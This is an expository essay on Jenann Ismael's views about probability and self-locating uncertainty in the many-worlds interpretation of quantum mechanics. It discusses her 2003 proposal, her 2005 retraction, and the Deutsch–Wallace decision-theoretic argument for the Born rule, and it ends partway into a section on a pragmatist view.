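# Jenann Ismael on Chance and Credence about the Future in an Everett Universe

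## The problem of probability when every outcome occurs

Physicists use quantum mechanics to describe atoms, electrons and light, and by extension everything larger. It assigns each physical system a quantum state, a mathematical object used to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed that this state always changes deterministically, even during a measurement. If so, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. This is the Everett interpretation, better known as the many-worlds interpretation.

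Probability is the most persistent difficulty for the Everett interpretation. Much of the evidence for quantum mechanics is statistical, yet an Everettian holds that every result with a nonzero probability is certain to happen. In *How to Combine Chance and Determinism*, the philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael (2003) asked how an observer who knows the laws and the whole physical state of such a universe could still be uncertain about what comes next.

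### One electron, two branches

Electrons have a property called spin, something like rotation about an axis. Whoever measures it along a chosen direction finds one of two results, "up" or "down". Suppose that an experimenter, Alice, sends an electron through a Stern–Gerlach apparatus, a magnet that deflects it towards the upper or the lower half of a photographic plate, where it leaves a spot. She has prepared the electron in the state

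√0.8 |up⟩ + √0.2 |down⟩

A sum of this kind is called a superposition, and the numbers in front of its terms, here about 0.89 and 0.45, are called amplitudes. By the Born rule, the probability of each outcome is the square of the size of its amplitude, so Alice should expect "up" with probability 0.8 and "down" with probability 0.2. If she repeats the experiment with many electrons, about four in five spots will normally lie in the upper half.

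Many textbooks add that the measurement makes the state collapse at random onto one of its terms. Everett dropped the collapse and kept only the Schrödinger equation, the deterministic law for how quantum states change. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, sets out what follows. An electron that is definitely "up" produces a spot above, and one that is definitely "down" produces a spot below. The Schrödinger equation acts on each term of a sum separately, so Alice's electron must produce both:

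√0.8 |up, spot above⟩ + √0.2 |down, spot below⟩

The same reasoning applies to Alice when she looks at the plate. One term contains an Alice who sees a spot above, and the other contains an Alice who sees a spot below. Each has an ordinary experience, and neither sees a blurred plate with half a spot in each place. Wallace (2026) uses Schrödinger's cat in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* to explain that neither term contains an observer who sees something indefinite.

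The two terms soon stop affecting each other. Light and air molecules bounce off the plate differently depending on where the spot is, which spreads a record of its position through the surroundings. This process, called decoherence, suppresses interference, the reinforcement and cancellation that superposed states show on a small scale. The universal quantum state then has two parts, called branches, that each behave like a single, roughly classical world. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude, so the "up" branch has weight 0.8 and the "down" branch 0.2.

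Speaking of exactly two branches is a simplification. According to Wallace, there is no fact about how many branches exist, even approximately, because a description that yields 100 of them at one scale yields 10,000 at a finer one. "The up branch" is shorthand for all the branches with a spot above, whose weights add up to 0.8. People also cannot feel the weight of their own branch. The physicist Lev Vaidman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), calls this weight a world's "measure of existence" and says that things look just as bright to an observer however small the weight is.

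### What Alice knows, and when

Before the measurement there is one Alice. If she knows the laws and the complete quantum state, she can deduce that there will be a branch with a spot above and a branch with a spot below, and what their weights are. In a game of dice, probability measures ignorance of how the dice will land, but Alice seems to have nothing to be ignorant of. Vaidman argues that she cannot sensibly ask whether she will be the one who sees "up" or the one who sees "down", because she stands in the same relation to both.

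Now suppose the electron hits the plate while Alice keeps her eyes shut. After branching, there are two Alices, neither of whom has seen a result. Each still knows the complete quantum state but can wonder which branch she is in. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing where one is in a world that one can otherwise describe completely. A walker with a perfect map has the same trouble if she cannot tell which of two identical valleys she is in. Each Alice knows that there is a spot above in one branch and a spot below in the other, but she does not know which of them is *here*. She can express what she lacks only with an indexical, a word such as "here", "now" or "I", whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where.

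The Vaidman window is the interval between branching and seeing the outcome. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, credit Vaidman with noticing its importance and build an account of the Born rule on it. On their view, the window occurs even when the observer's eyes are open. *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014) argues that even the quickest experimenter passes through such a period, though it may be too brief to notice or to reason in.

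Vaidman and Saunders disagree about whether there is always a period after a measurement when the observer can be ignorant of which branch she is in. In Vaidman's original version, from 1998, the experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and assistants carry the sleeper to one room or another depending on the result. On waking, with eyes still closed, the experimenter is asked "In which room are you?" and does not know the answer, although there is one. Vaidman (2025), in *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*, insists that the two rooms are necessary. If Alice merely shuts her eyes in front of the plate, he thinks there is one Alice who belongs to both branches, so there is no fact for her to be ignorant of. Saunders disagrees because he takes the states of the two unseeing observers to differ physically already.

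Gao (2026), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, goes further and argues that no observer can ever have self-locating uncertainty. On Gao's account, an observer is in one branch rather than another only if their physical state carries a record of the result. They are uncertain only if the part of them that forms beliefs has no access to that record, but then that part is not in any particular branch. The argument seems too strong. Gao's definition of being in a branch also allows a suitable correlation with the result in place of an internal record, and a sleeper's position in one room or the other is such a correlation. People often don't know where their bodies are, so the two-room experiment gives a secure case of self-locating uncertainty. Vaidman concedes that most experiments are not like it, but answers that blindfolding the observers could hardly change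 the statistics of their results.

Once the two Alices open their eyes, one is sure that the spot here is above and the other that it is below. Ismael's later view depends on whether the Alice who sees "down" has reason to be more surprised than the other.

People ordinarily use the Born rule before an experiment, to decide what to expect and how to bet, but the Vaidman window comes afterwards. Vaidman connects the two with a definition. Both of Alice's successors, with their eyes shut, should give "down" a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.2, so we may call 0.2 the probability of "down" for Alice beforehand. Saunders suggests that anticipating future uncertainty is arguably already a kind of uncertainty. This gives Alice a number before the experiment, but it doesn't supply a fact that she is ignorant of at that point.

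### Two problems, three tasks

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, distinguishes two problems. The incoherence problem is whether it makes sense to talk about probability at all when every result is certain to occur. The quantitative problem is why the probabilities, if there are any, should be those of the Born rule.

Solving the incoherence problem need not justify the Born rule. Suppose that Alice, with her eyes shut, is uncertain which branch she is in. She might reason that there are two possibilities and give each a credence of one half. Her reasoning is intelligible, but it disagrees with the Born rule. Khawaja takes this approach in *Conquering Mount Everett*, setting aside the incoherence problem and then attacking the Born rule. The disagreement would not show if the branches had equal weights, so an example with weights of 0.8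 and 0.2 is a better test than one with even odds.

The difference is clearer when the measurement is repeated. If Alice measures ten electrons, and each possible sequence of results counts as one branch, there are 1,024 branches. Only 45 of these sequences contain exactly eight "ups", but their combined weight is about 0.30, whereas the 252 sequences with exactly five "ups" have a combined weight of less than 0.03. As the number of measurements grows, sequences with about 80 per cent "ups" come to have nearly all the weight, even though the great majority of sequences have about half. Actual laboratory records resemble the sequences with high weight. An Everettian needs a reason to base expectations on weight rather than number.

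Greaves thinks that Everettians would lose two things if they did without probability. The first is guidance about how to act, since someone who expects to have several future selves still has to choose. The second is their reason for believing quantum mechanics. If the theory implies only that every result with a non-zero amplitude occurs somewhere, almost any record of results fits it, so a good fit is not evidence for it. Greaves concludes that Everettians need something to play the role of probability, but not that it must involve uncertainty.

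Ismael divides the problem slightly differently. A history can be pictured as a sequence of measurement results, and the Everett universe as a tree in which every possible sequence is a path. To interpret probability in that setting, Ismael says, one must at least extract the tree from the universal quantum state, show how there can be chance under deterministic laws, and defend the Born rule as the method for calculating it. The second task is, in effect, the incoherence problem, and the third is the quantitative one. The 2003 paper is about the second. Ismael judged that the most progress had been made on the third and left it to others; the best-known attempt, by David Deutsch and David Wallace, starts from principles of rational choice.

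Extracting the tree of branches from a quantum state is difficult because one can split the state into terms in infinitely many ways, just as one can describe an arrow on paper as so far north plus so far east, or as so far north-east plus so far north-west. Each choice of directions is a basis, and the problem is to explain why the branches should be "spot above" and "spot below" rather than two mixtures of them. Ismael briefly compares the preferred basis to the present moment. A moment is "now" only relative to someone located in time, and likewise a basis might be preferred only relative to the physical situation of an observer or instrument. Ismael leaves open what feature of the situation would fix the basis. The more usual answer today is decoherence. Branches in which large objects have definite positions last long enough for someone to perceive them, while the mixtures split up almost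 at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vaidman reports that the problem no longer counts as a serious objection, though he notes that some critics think one must add something to the bare mathematics.

### What could the 0.8 be a probability of?

After setting out the tree, Ismael looks for what the paper calls a "picking" event, something that could turn out either way when one Alice becomes two, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. But nothing gets picked, because both results occur, and each is as actual to the people in its branch as the other is to the people in theirs.

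One proposal is that the Born rule describes frequencies rather than the outcome for a single electron. A quantum version of Bernoulli's theorem, the law of large numbers, connects the weights with relative frequencies in very long runs, so 0.8 can be taken as the limit of such a frequency across the whole universe. A variant, which Ismael attributes to Michael Lockwood and Deutsch, takes 0.8 as the measure of the set of future histories in which this electron comes out "up". Ismael objects that neither proposal supplies a probability for the single case or any genuine uncertainty. Even if Alice knows every frequency and measure in advance, she still feels, as she waits for her one spot, that she has something left to find out.

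The strength of this objection depends on how much one trusts that feeling. Frequency theories also have trouble with single cases in a single-branch universe, and a philosopher who is content with them despite that could accept them in an Everett universe too. Greaves would tell Alice that she already knows everything that will happen to her and that her suspense is a mistake. Ismael wants to vindicate the suspense, and this requirement rules out the frequencies more than anything in the physics does.

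One proposal is that Alice's body ends up in both branches while her consciousness travels down only one, and 0.8 is the chance that it goes "up". David Albert and Barry Loewer developed a version of this in 1988, the many-minds interpretation, in which every conscious being has a continuous infinity of minds and each mind moves at random into one branch or another with the Born probabilities. Ismael objects that such a traveller is no part of physics, since the Schrödinger equation does not govern where it goes, and asks in a footnote whether Alice's counterparts would need travellers of their own, coordinated to take different paths. Albert and Loewer's version avoids the footnote's problem, because with infinitely many minds there are always enough for every branch, but it still faces her main objection. Everett's proposal was attractive because it removed a random process from the theory,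 and the many-minds interpretation adds one back, attached to entities that are not otherwise part of physics.

A more modest proposal drops the travelling mind and relies on personal identity. Perhaps only one of the two later observers is Alice, and she is wondering which. Everett himself would have resisted this. Tappenden (2019), in *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, quotes an unpublished manuscript in which Everett imagines an intelligent amoeba that keeps dividing, each offspring having the parent's memories, so that it has not a life line but "a life tree". Ismael argues that both later Alices bear the same physical relations to the earlier one. Both remember her morning, and both have bodies continuous with hers, so if only one of them is really Alice, no physical fact makes it so. The proposal therefore amounts to the travelling mind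 again, because the fact about identity would not supervene on the physics, meaning that two universes could be physically identical and differ over which observer was Alice.

Although one of the two Alices has four times the weight of the other, picking out Alice by weight doesn't give her the probability of 0.8 she needs. A rule such as "Alice is whoever is in the heavier branch" would make it certain that she sees "up". Identifying a branch by its result has the same problem, because the "up" branch has a spot above with probability 1.

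Saunders suggests that if a person is a whole history extended over time, then two people were present before the measurement. They had shared every stage up to then, and neither could know which of the two she was. Vaidman answers that nothing distinguishes the two while they coincide, so neither has anything to be ignorant of.

Alice has no names for the branches. Before the measurement, she would need a way to refer to one branch without specifying its result, so that she could wonder whether the spot in that branch will be above or below. She would also need to do this without adding anything to the physics. In 2003, Ismael proposed that the word "here" can refer to a branch in this way, but only for someone who is already in it.

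## Ismael's 2003 proposal and the retraction of 2005

The argument for "here" starts from a symmetry between the two spots that Alice's measurement will produce, one in each branch. Both stand in the same spatial, temporal and causal relations to everything that happened before the measurement. An indexical refers by means of such relations, so before the measurement Alice has no word that refers to one spot rather than the other. She can only ask whether there will be an "up" result somewhere, and she already knows there will.

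Branching ends the symmetry, because each later Alice is in contact with only one of the spots and can talk about the result *here*. Ismael proposed that the Born probability of "up" is the probability that the result here is "up", where "here" refers to the branch of whichever Alice uses it. The probability depends only on the past, which the two Alices share, so both assign 0.8 to "up" and 0.2 to "down", although they will see different results.

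So far, the argument provides probabilities only for someone who has already branched. In the abstract of the 2003 paper, Ismael promises genuine uncertainty about the future, which requires a further step. Suppose that worlds had names, or came in flavours, so that "the chocolate world" described exactly one of them. Alice could then ask beforehand how probable "up" is in the chocolate world, and the Born rule would give 0.8. Ismael infers that Alice's difficulty is only linguistic. The events that have the probabilities exist, but she cannot refer to them until she is in the right place.

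This step doesn't work. If flavour is a physical feature, the complete quantum state includes it. Alice knows that state, so she knows whether "up" goes with chocolate or with grape, and her credence that the chocolate world has an "up" result should be 1 or 0. She could still wonder only which world is hers, and before branching she belongs to both. If flavour is not physical, the result in the chocolate world is an extra fact that the physics doesn't settle, the kind Ismael set out to avoid. So a richer vocabulary doesn't give Alice anything to which she should assign a credence of 0.8. The reason is in one of Ismael's footnotes. Alice could describe the different worlds in advance only if something already distinguished them, and their common ancestry rules that out.

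### A deterministic whole with undetermined parts

Ismael's account of how chance can exist under deterministic laws does not depend on the argument from names. In a deterministic universe, the state of the whole at one time fixes its state at later times, but the history of a part need not fix what happens in that part.

Ismael's example is a spherically symmetric particle that decays into two indistinguishable particles, which fly off in opposite directions. The laws fix when the decay happens and the line along which the two particles travel, so anyone who knows the laws can predict that one will go left and one will go right. But because the two have the same history up to the decay, someone who knows only that history cannot work out where *this* particle is now.

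Branches behave in the same way. The state before Alice's measurement fixes that there will be an "up" branch and a "down" branch, but both have the same past, so that past does not determine the result in either. Ismael locates the missing information in the other branches. If there were only two branches and Alice could receive a message from the other one reporting "down", she could deduce that her own result was "up". No such message arrives, because decoherence has isolated the branches from each other. With each measurement, an observer is in contact with a smaller part of the universe.

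This is a weaker notion of chance than many people have in mind. Nothing happens at random, and Ismael calls the probabilities epistemic, meaning they concern what someone is in a position to know. The example also doesn't supply numerical probabilities. One might give each direction a probability of one half because the two particles are alike, but no such symmetry yields 0.8 and 0.2. And people can ask about *this* particle only after the decay has produced it.

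### Why "here" and not "I"

Ismael rejects reading "the result here" as "the result that I see", which would make the Born rule a rule about observers. Only someone inside the universe can ask what the result here is, but that doesn't make the question about the person who asks it. Similarly, the question of what sea molluscs eat is about molluscs, even though nobody would ask it if there were no minds. A photographic plate in an empty laboratory would still have a spot above or below in its own branch.

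According to Ismael, people readily imagine a self with an open future because of the way memory and grammar work together. Alice can speak of "my past" because a single causal chain leads back from her present thoughts to earlier ones. In an Everett universe, no single chain leads forward. A universe without branching normally has one, but people there can't make use of it, because information travels only from past to future. Like people in an Everett universe, they plan for whoever will inherit their beliefs and wishes. The word "I" behaves like a name, which suggests that all these thoughts must belong to one object with a known past and an undecided future. In place of such an object, Ismael sees only successive thoughts, each of which refers to its own thinker, and the causal relations that link them.

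This is a plausible explanation of why people add a travelling consciousness to the Everett interpretation, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise to vindicate Alice's suspense. If "my future self" does not refer to one of her successors, "What will I see?" has no single answer for her to wait for. Ismael reports that imagining life in an Everett universe feels no different from waiting for an ordinary chancy result. That may be true, but if the feeling is the same in both cases, it cannot be evidence that Alice has something left to find out.

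### The retraction

In *Uncertainty and probability for branching selves* (2006), the philosopher Peter Lewis argued that no existing attempt to base Everettian probability on uncertainty succeeds, because the uncertainty is either spurious or "in the wrong place" to yield probabilistic predictions. Ismael had commented on the paper at a 2005 meeting of the American Philosophical Association. She opened those comments, *Replies to Peter Lewis "Uncertainty and Probability for Branching Selves"* (2005), by conceding Lewis's objection, which she found so convincing that she could not believe she had ever held the opposite view until she looked up her own abstract.

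If the universe literally branches, Ismael now says, "there is nothing, pre-measurement, to be uncertain about". Uncertainty about the present remains, because after branching Alice may know the laws and the complete history of the world and still not know the result in her own branch. Ismael adds in a note that Alice would not have even this uncertainty if branching happened at the moment she became conscious of the result. Peter Lewis did not deny that the uncertainty after branching is genuine, but he doubted that it could support predictions, and Ismael disputes that it needs to.

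In the 2005 reply, the Born probabilities are degrees of surprise, which Ismael calls the retrospective analogue of expectation. When Alice opens her eyes and sees "down", she becomes certain of the result, so 0.2 is no longer her credence. It is the probability of "down" given only the past that she shares with the other Alice, and it measures how typical her situation is among observers with that past. She has reason to be more surprised than the Alice who sees "up".

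People can feel this kind of surprise without having wondered about the outcome beforehand. Someone born on 29 February can reasonably find the date unusual, because it normally occurs only once in 1,461 days, even though they never waited to learn their birthday. But the probability of a birthday can be found by counting days or people, whereas counting Alice's two successors would give one half. Ismael speaks of the probability that an "arbitrary" branch has a given result, which is 0.2 only if one selects branches by weight. The Born rule can therefore describe retrospective surprise, but such surprise doesn't justify the rule.

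"Surprise" is also a slightly misleading word. If Alice measures ten electrons, any particular sequence with eight "ups" has a weight of only about 0.007, but she would not be surprised to see one. She would be surprised by a record with only two "ups", because all such sequences together have very little weight. It is safer to treat the term as a name for a probability conditional on the shared past than as a description of a feeling.

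Much of this was already in the 2003 paper. Ismael wrote there that each later observer should use the probabilities to judge how surprised to be, given the history she shares with the others. In a later passage, which Ismael quotes in the reply, she adds that one can single out a result and be surprised by it only by looking back from one's own branch. She claimed more in the abstract and the remarks about suspense than these passages support. But in 2003 Ismael objected to frequency theories partly because they left Alice with nothing to wait for, and since the retraction the same is true of her own view. It still gives a probability to a single result, but only for someone already in the right branch. Beforehand, Alice has only a general probability, which applies to a type of event, such as an "up" result in a measurement of this kind.

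### Worlds that never share a past

The concession applies only to literal branching, in which branches share a single past. In the rival view, divergence, worlds never share parts. They match exactly up to the measurement and differ after it. So there are two Alices from the start, each with her own electron, and each measurement has only one result. When Alice says "I wonder how this measurement will turn out", "this" refers to the measurement in her own world. Ismael described this picture in 2003 but worked with literal branching because it makes the problem hardest. In the 2005 reply, Ismael accepts that divergence would restore uncertainty before the measurement.

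Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, argues that the mathematics is compatible with both overlap and divergence. Worlds overlap if they have a part in common, as two roads do when they share a stretch of asphalt. Diagrams of a branching tree suggest that worlds do overlap. But one can also represent each world by a single vector for its whole history. The vectors for different histories are orthogonal (at right angles), and Saunders constructs a definition of "part" on which orthogonal vectors have no part in common. He grants that one could instead represent the earlier Alice by the sum of all the histories that agree up to that time. She would then overlap with all her successors, and her uncertainty would disappear. Saunders prefers divergence because he thinks that metaphysics should make sense of our best physical theory.

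Saunders makes a related point by writing the state before the measurement in two ways:

(√0.8 |up⟩ + √0.2 |down⟩) |Alice ready⟩ = √0.8 |up⟩ |Alice ready⟩ + √0.2 |down⟩ |Alice ready⟩

The left-hand side suggests one Alice and a superposed electron. The right-hand side suggests two Alices, each with an electron of definite spin, though neither knows which spin hers has. Saunders asks why we must read the state the first way. One reason is that the same state can be written in terms of spin along another axis, which would suggest a different pair of Alices. Only the coming measurement makes "up" and "down" the relevant division. Saunders would probably accept this, since he holds that how people pick themselves out need not depend only on the present. But Alice's ignorance before the measurement then depends on how one chooses to describe her, and no experiment could test that choice.

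The philosopher Alastair Wilson bases an indexical account of chance on divergence. The Everett worlds are the alternative possibilities, and "actual" refers to the speaker's own world much as "here" refers to the speaker's own place. The chance of "up" then concerns what kind of world the speaker is in. Wilson agrees that physics does not settle the choice between the two pictures, but argues that Everettians who choose literal branching cannot make clear sense of objective probability. His account does what Ismael's "here" was supposed to do in 2003, because each speaker is in a single world both before and after the measurement.

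The current view closest to Ismael's 2003 proposal is Isaac Wilhelm's "centered Everett interpretation", which Romagosa examines in *Centered Chance in the Everett Interpretation*. A centered proposition is one whose truth depends on who or where one is, such as "It is raining here". For Wilhelm, Born probabilities are objective chances that such propositions are true, and the Born rule is a physical law. Ismael, by contrast, treated the probabilities as epistemic and wanted to add nothing to the physics. Romagosa points out that Wilhelm's view conflicts with the orthodox assumption that fundamental laws concern only uncentered facts. It also seems to face the difficulty Ismael conceded. "I will see 'up'" is certain to be true if it is true whenever one of Alice's successors sees "up", but if its truth depends on one particular successor, something has to determine which successor that is.

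### Two speakers with one voice

In *Branching and Uncertainty*, Saunders and Wallace (2008) tried to secure uncertainty before a measurement, regardless of whether worlds branch or diverge, by proposing a semantics, a set of rules for what words refer to and when sentences are true. On their proposal, a person belongs to one complete history. When Alice speaks before the measurement, a single sound therefore counts as two utterances, one for each history that contains it. "I will see 'up'" is true in one history and false in the other, and neither speaker can tell which history is hers.

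Belnap and Müller, in *Branching with Uncertain Semantics*, complained that the promised rules never appear in the paper, though Saunders does state some in his chapter on chance. They offered a more exact version based on branching-time logic, which assesses a sentence relative to a moment and one of the histories running through it. They call a situation objectively uncertain if it has several possible outcomes that cannot occur together. This definition describes the situation rather than what anyone knows, so it doesn't give Alice anything to find out.

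Tappenden (2007), in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, objected that identifying who is speaking does not settle whom "I" refers to. In his example, an observer called Hydra is about to become HydraUP and HydraDOWN. Normally "I" refers to a person by way of the body that produces the word. Before branching, though, one body produces one word on behalf of both Hydras, and nothing connects HydraUP's "I" with HydraUP rather than HydraDOWN. Tappenden concludes that "I don't know which of them I am" is unintelligible, like "That is green" when "that" refers to nothing, and so expresses no ignorance. He prefers Theodore Sider's view that a person is a momentary stage and that later stages are people she *will be*. On this view, Hydra knows that she will see "up" and that she will also see "down". Lu (2022), in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum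 Mechanics*, likewise argues that treating persons as whole histories cannot solve the incoherence problem if there is only one mental state before branching.

*Saunders and Wallace reply* (2008) denies that reference needs any mechanism beyond the way people use words. Saunders and Wallace point out that they have provided no mechanism connecting "is a hatstand" with all the hatstands either. If Tappenden wants a causal link between a speaker and the word "I", there is one within each world. They also accuse him of begging the question, because if the Everett interpretation is true, people have always lived in a branching universe, and everything we know about how words refer comes from there. They say they are looking for "serviceability" rather than deep truths about persons.

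The reply defends ordinary speech well, since it lets an Everettian say "I don't know what I will see" without contradiction. But Ismael's concession was about whether Alice has a question whose answer she doesn't know, and counting one sound as two utterances doesn't mean she has two thoughts. If the worlds diverge, there are two thinkers, and Tappenden's objection no longer applies. If they literally branch, the semantics makes her sentence acceptable without giving her anything to be ignorant of.

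Bacciagaluppi and Ismael (2015), in *Essay Review*, raised a similar complaint about Wallace's book *The Emergent Multiverse*. Wallace relies on the principle of charity, under which interpreters assign meanings that make most of what people say true. On his reading, people in an Everett universe who call an event uncertain mean that it happens in some future branches but not all. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael answer that this is plainly different from "one thing happens, I know not which". If you know that Elm Street forks at the park and goes both ways, you are lying when you tell someone you don't know whether it curves left or right there. They also compare Wallace's reading with attempts to justify ancient medical practices scientifically, since showing that a treatment worked doesn't vindicate the magical beliefs behind it.

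The comparison with Elm Street works well against Wallace's definition but is less decisive against Saunders's rules, because those rules leave each speaker ignorant of which history is hers. Against the rules, Bacciagaluppi and Ismael rely on the older objection that, on most standard readings of Everett, Alice cannot direct a thought at one particular successor. Saunders also offers a weaker, purely behavioural sense of uncertainty. If Alice prepares only for "up", one of her successors will be unprepared, so she should insure against both results, as an uncertain person would. But someone who sends a parcel down each arm of Elm Street also prepares for both without being ignorant of anything.

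Bacciagaluppi and Ismael think that Wallace could admit that the Everett interpretation conflicts with some ordinary ways of thinking. His account of probability doesn't need Alice to be uncertain, because it rests on how she should choose when she knows that every result will occur.

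## How to decide before the universe branches

Suppose someone offers Alice a bet before she measures her electron. The bet costs $6 and pays $10 if the result is "up". "Up" has weight 0.8 and "down" has weight 0.2. Alice knows that if she buys the bet, one of her successors will end up $4 richer and the other $6 poorer, but she still has to decide whether to buy it.

Ismael's 2003 paper gives no rule for such decisions. Retrospective surprise can't guide them, because it comes after Alice has won or lost, and she needs to know what the bet is worth beforehand. Suppose she values every dollar equally. If she counts the branches by their weights, the bet is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8, so she should buy it. If she counts the two branches equally, it is worth only $5, so she should refuse.

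### Five equal parts

In 1999 Deutsch argued that a rational person in an Everett universe must base decisions on the weights of branches, and Wallace has since published several improved versions of the argument. It builds on the standard result in decision theory that, if someone's preferences among bets meet certain consistency conditions, they act as if they gave each outcome a probability and chose the bet with the highest expected value. That result still allows two rational people to give different probabilities to the same event, such as rain tomorrow. Greaves points out that the Deutsch–Wallace proof is much stronger, because it requires everyone to use the same numbers for quantum measurements, the ones given by the Born rule.

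The proof starts with two branches of equal weight. Steeger and Read (2026), in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, reproduce this step from Wallace's 2012 book. Imagine that Alice can choose between a game that pays on "up" and a game that pays on "down". The two games lead to these states:

√0.5 |up, paid⟩ + √0.5 |down, unpaid⟩

√0.5 |down, paid⟩ + √0.5 |up, unpaid⟩

Alice cares about the money and not about the spin, so she shouldn't mind if someone later erases every record of the spin and leaves only the record of payment. After the erasure, both games lead to the same state:

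√0.5 |erased, paid⟩ + √0.5 |erased, unpaid⟩

If two choices produce the same physical state, Alice has no reason to prefer either. She should therefore value a prize on "up" as much as the same prize on "down", and count each result as one half. By similar reasoning, she should count each of five equally weighted results as one fifth.

Erasure alone doesn't settle the case of 0.8 and 0.2, because the paid branch would have weight 0.8 in one game and 0.2 in the other. Deutsch's solution was to redescribe the measurement as one with equal weights. Alice first links her electron to a second system with five distinguishable states, numbered 1 to 5:

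√0.8 |up⟩ + √0.2 |down⟩ → √0.2 ( |up, 1⟩ + |up, 2⟩ + |up, 3⟩ + |up, 4⟩ + |down, 5⟩ )

She then reads the number instead of the spin. Each number has weight 0.2, so each counts as one fifth. Numbers 1 to 4 all mean "up", so "up" counts as four fifths and the bet is worth $8. The same method works for any pair of weights that are fractions, and a further step extends it to weights that are not.

### Why the apparatus matters

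So far, the argument gives the value of a bet on a measurement with five results, but Alice's original apparatus has only two. To cover her case, Deutsch needs a further assumption, which he didn't state and which Wallace later named measurement neutrality. Under this assumption, a rational person doesn't care how the measurement works, given the state, the quantity measured and the payoffs.

Greaves shows that this rules out branch counting, though it sounds harmless. Someone who gives every branch equal importance refuses Alice's bet on the original apparatus, where one branch in two pays, but buys it on the five-way apparatus, where four in five pay. They accept the proof for equal weights and the $8 price for the five-way measurement. They object only to applying that price to the original apparatus.

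Wallace's 2012 version relies instead on branching indifference, the assumption that Alice shouldn't care about an operation that multiplies her future selves without changing what any of them receives. Splitting the "up" branch into four therefore can't change the value of the bet, so the bet must have been worth $8 before the split. A branch counter will reject this assumption too, since four winners seem better than one. Greaves and Wallace reply that nobody can follow a policy of counting branches, because there is no fact about how many branches there are.

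Steeger and Read draw on work by the physicist André Mandolesi to identify another problem with the erasures. An erasure must turn "up, paid" and "down, paid" into the same final state. The Schrödinger equation allows each change separately, but no single process that obeys it can turn two orthogonal states into the same one. If both states were branches of one universe, whether one Alice could erase her record would depend on what the Alice in the other branch was doing, even though branches are supposed to be isolated from each other. Steeger and Read avoid erasures by treating states as equivalent when they differ only by a symmetry, such as swapping "up" and "down".

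This repair gives up an advantage that Wallace claimed for the Everett interpretation. With an ordinary die, he argued, the symmetry between the faces cannot fully justify equal probabilities, because something in the initial conditions breaks it and makes one side land face up. In an Everett universe every result occurs, so nothing breaks the symmetry. Steeger and Read's version works equally well for a theory in which the state collapses and only one result occurs.

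### Three reasons to use decision theory

Even if the proof is valid, it applies a theory of choice under uncertainty to someone who is certain about what will happen. Greaves considers three ways to justify this: uncertainty about the future, an argument from later uncertainty, and the caring measure.

Saunders argued for uncertainty about the future by elimination. Alice shouldn't expect oblivion, because having two successors is not like dying. She can't expect to see both results at once, because neither successor will. So she should expect to see exactly one, without knowing which. Greaves replies that Alice should expect to see "up" and should expect to see "down", though not both together. To be uncertain, Alice would have to be ignorant of some fact, but since she has two successors, there is no fact about what her only successor will see. Defining uncertainty as giving importance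 to both results when choosing doesn't help, because uncertainty was supposed to justify doing that, and the justification would then be circular.

Ismael had to accept the same conclusion in 2005. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, adds that decision theory doesn't require the decision-maker to survive. Someone on their deathbed can still choose between ways of providing for a child. Uncertainty about which successor one will become cannot be what makes such choices rational.

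The reflection argument starts from the Vaidman window, when both later Alices have their eyes shut and are uncertain which branch they are in, so decision theory applies to them in the ordinary way. Greaves adds Wallace's principle that if it is rational to decide now on a strategy for later, and one learns nothing relevant in between, one should not change the strategy. The earlier Alice should therefore adopt the policy her successors would choose with their eyes shut.

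Under a reflection principle for beliefs, people should adopt now the beliefs they expect to have later. Ismael rejects this principle in her *Replies to Peter Lewis* because it applies only to someone with a single successor. After the universe branches, one Alice will correctly believe that the result here is "up", and the other that it is "down". If the earlier Alice adopted both beliefs, she would contradict herself.

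This objection does not refute Greaves's version. Greaves also denies that the earlier Alice can take over her successors' beliefs, because the question "Which branch am I in?" doesn't yet apply to her. But a strategy such as "pay up to $8 for this bet" does apply to her, and her two successors agree on it until they open their eyes.

Having two successors may still cause trouble for Greaves's principle. Each later Alice is deciding about a gamble with her own money, while the earlier Alice is deciding how to distribute gains and losses between two people who will both exist. She might refuse to make one of them pay for the other's winnings, even if each would take the gamble for herself. She would not be changing her mind without new information, because the two decisions concern different things. According to Steeger and Read, Sebens and Carroll use thought experiments about duplication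 to question a similar requirement of consistency over time in Wallace's proof. Reflection also can't supply the Born rule by itself. If the successors with their eyes shut gave each branch a credence of one half, reflection would require the earlier Alice to price the gamble at $5 too.

Greaves accepts that the reflection argument works but thinks it hides the real reason for Alice's choice. If Alice lets her "down" successor lose $6 so that her "up" successor gains $4, she does so because she cares more about the "up" successor, not because both will briefly wonder where they are. On this view, the numbers in the proof form a caring measure. Greaves builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of survival. As she reads him, what matters is that there will be later people who are similar enough to oneself and causally connected to oneself in the right way. Both successors qualify, so Alice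 should care about both. Decision theory then weighs actual successors against each other, rather than the possible ones it normally weighs.

The caring measure solves the problem of certainty, but Greaves admits that it leaves measurement neutrality in need of a defence. If Alice were uncertain about a single result, the inner workings of the apparatus would hardly matter to her. But if she cares about all her successors, she might reasonably care how many of them the apparatus produces. Greaves doesn't think measurement neutrality can be defended independently of the Born rule. She concludes that Everettians should accept the Born rule more or less as a basic principle of rational choice, supported by the lack of coherent alternatives. The proof shows that this principle is consistent with the rest of decision theory, but it would not persuade someone who rejected the principle.

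Greaves compares this with self-interest. No argument can force someone to care about the person who will wake up in their bed tomorrow, but we still think they should. The comparison makes a basic principle easier to defend, but people agree less about branch weight than about caring for their future selves.

### A bet as a policy

Bacciagaluppi and Ismael think that Everettians do not need to appeal to a requirement of rationality. They propose a pragmatist view on which probabilities are tools for people whose experience is confined to a single history, rather than part of what the theory says exists.

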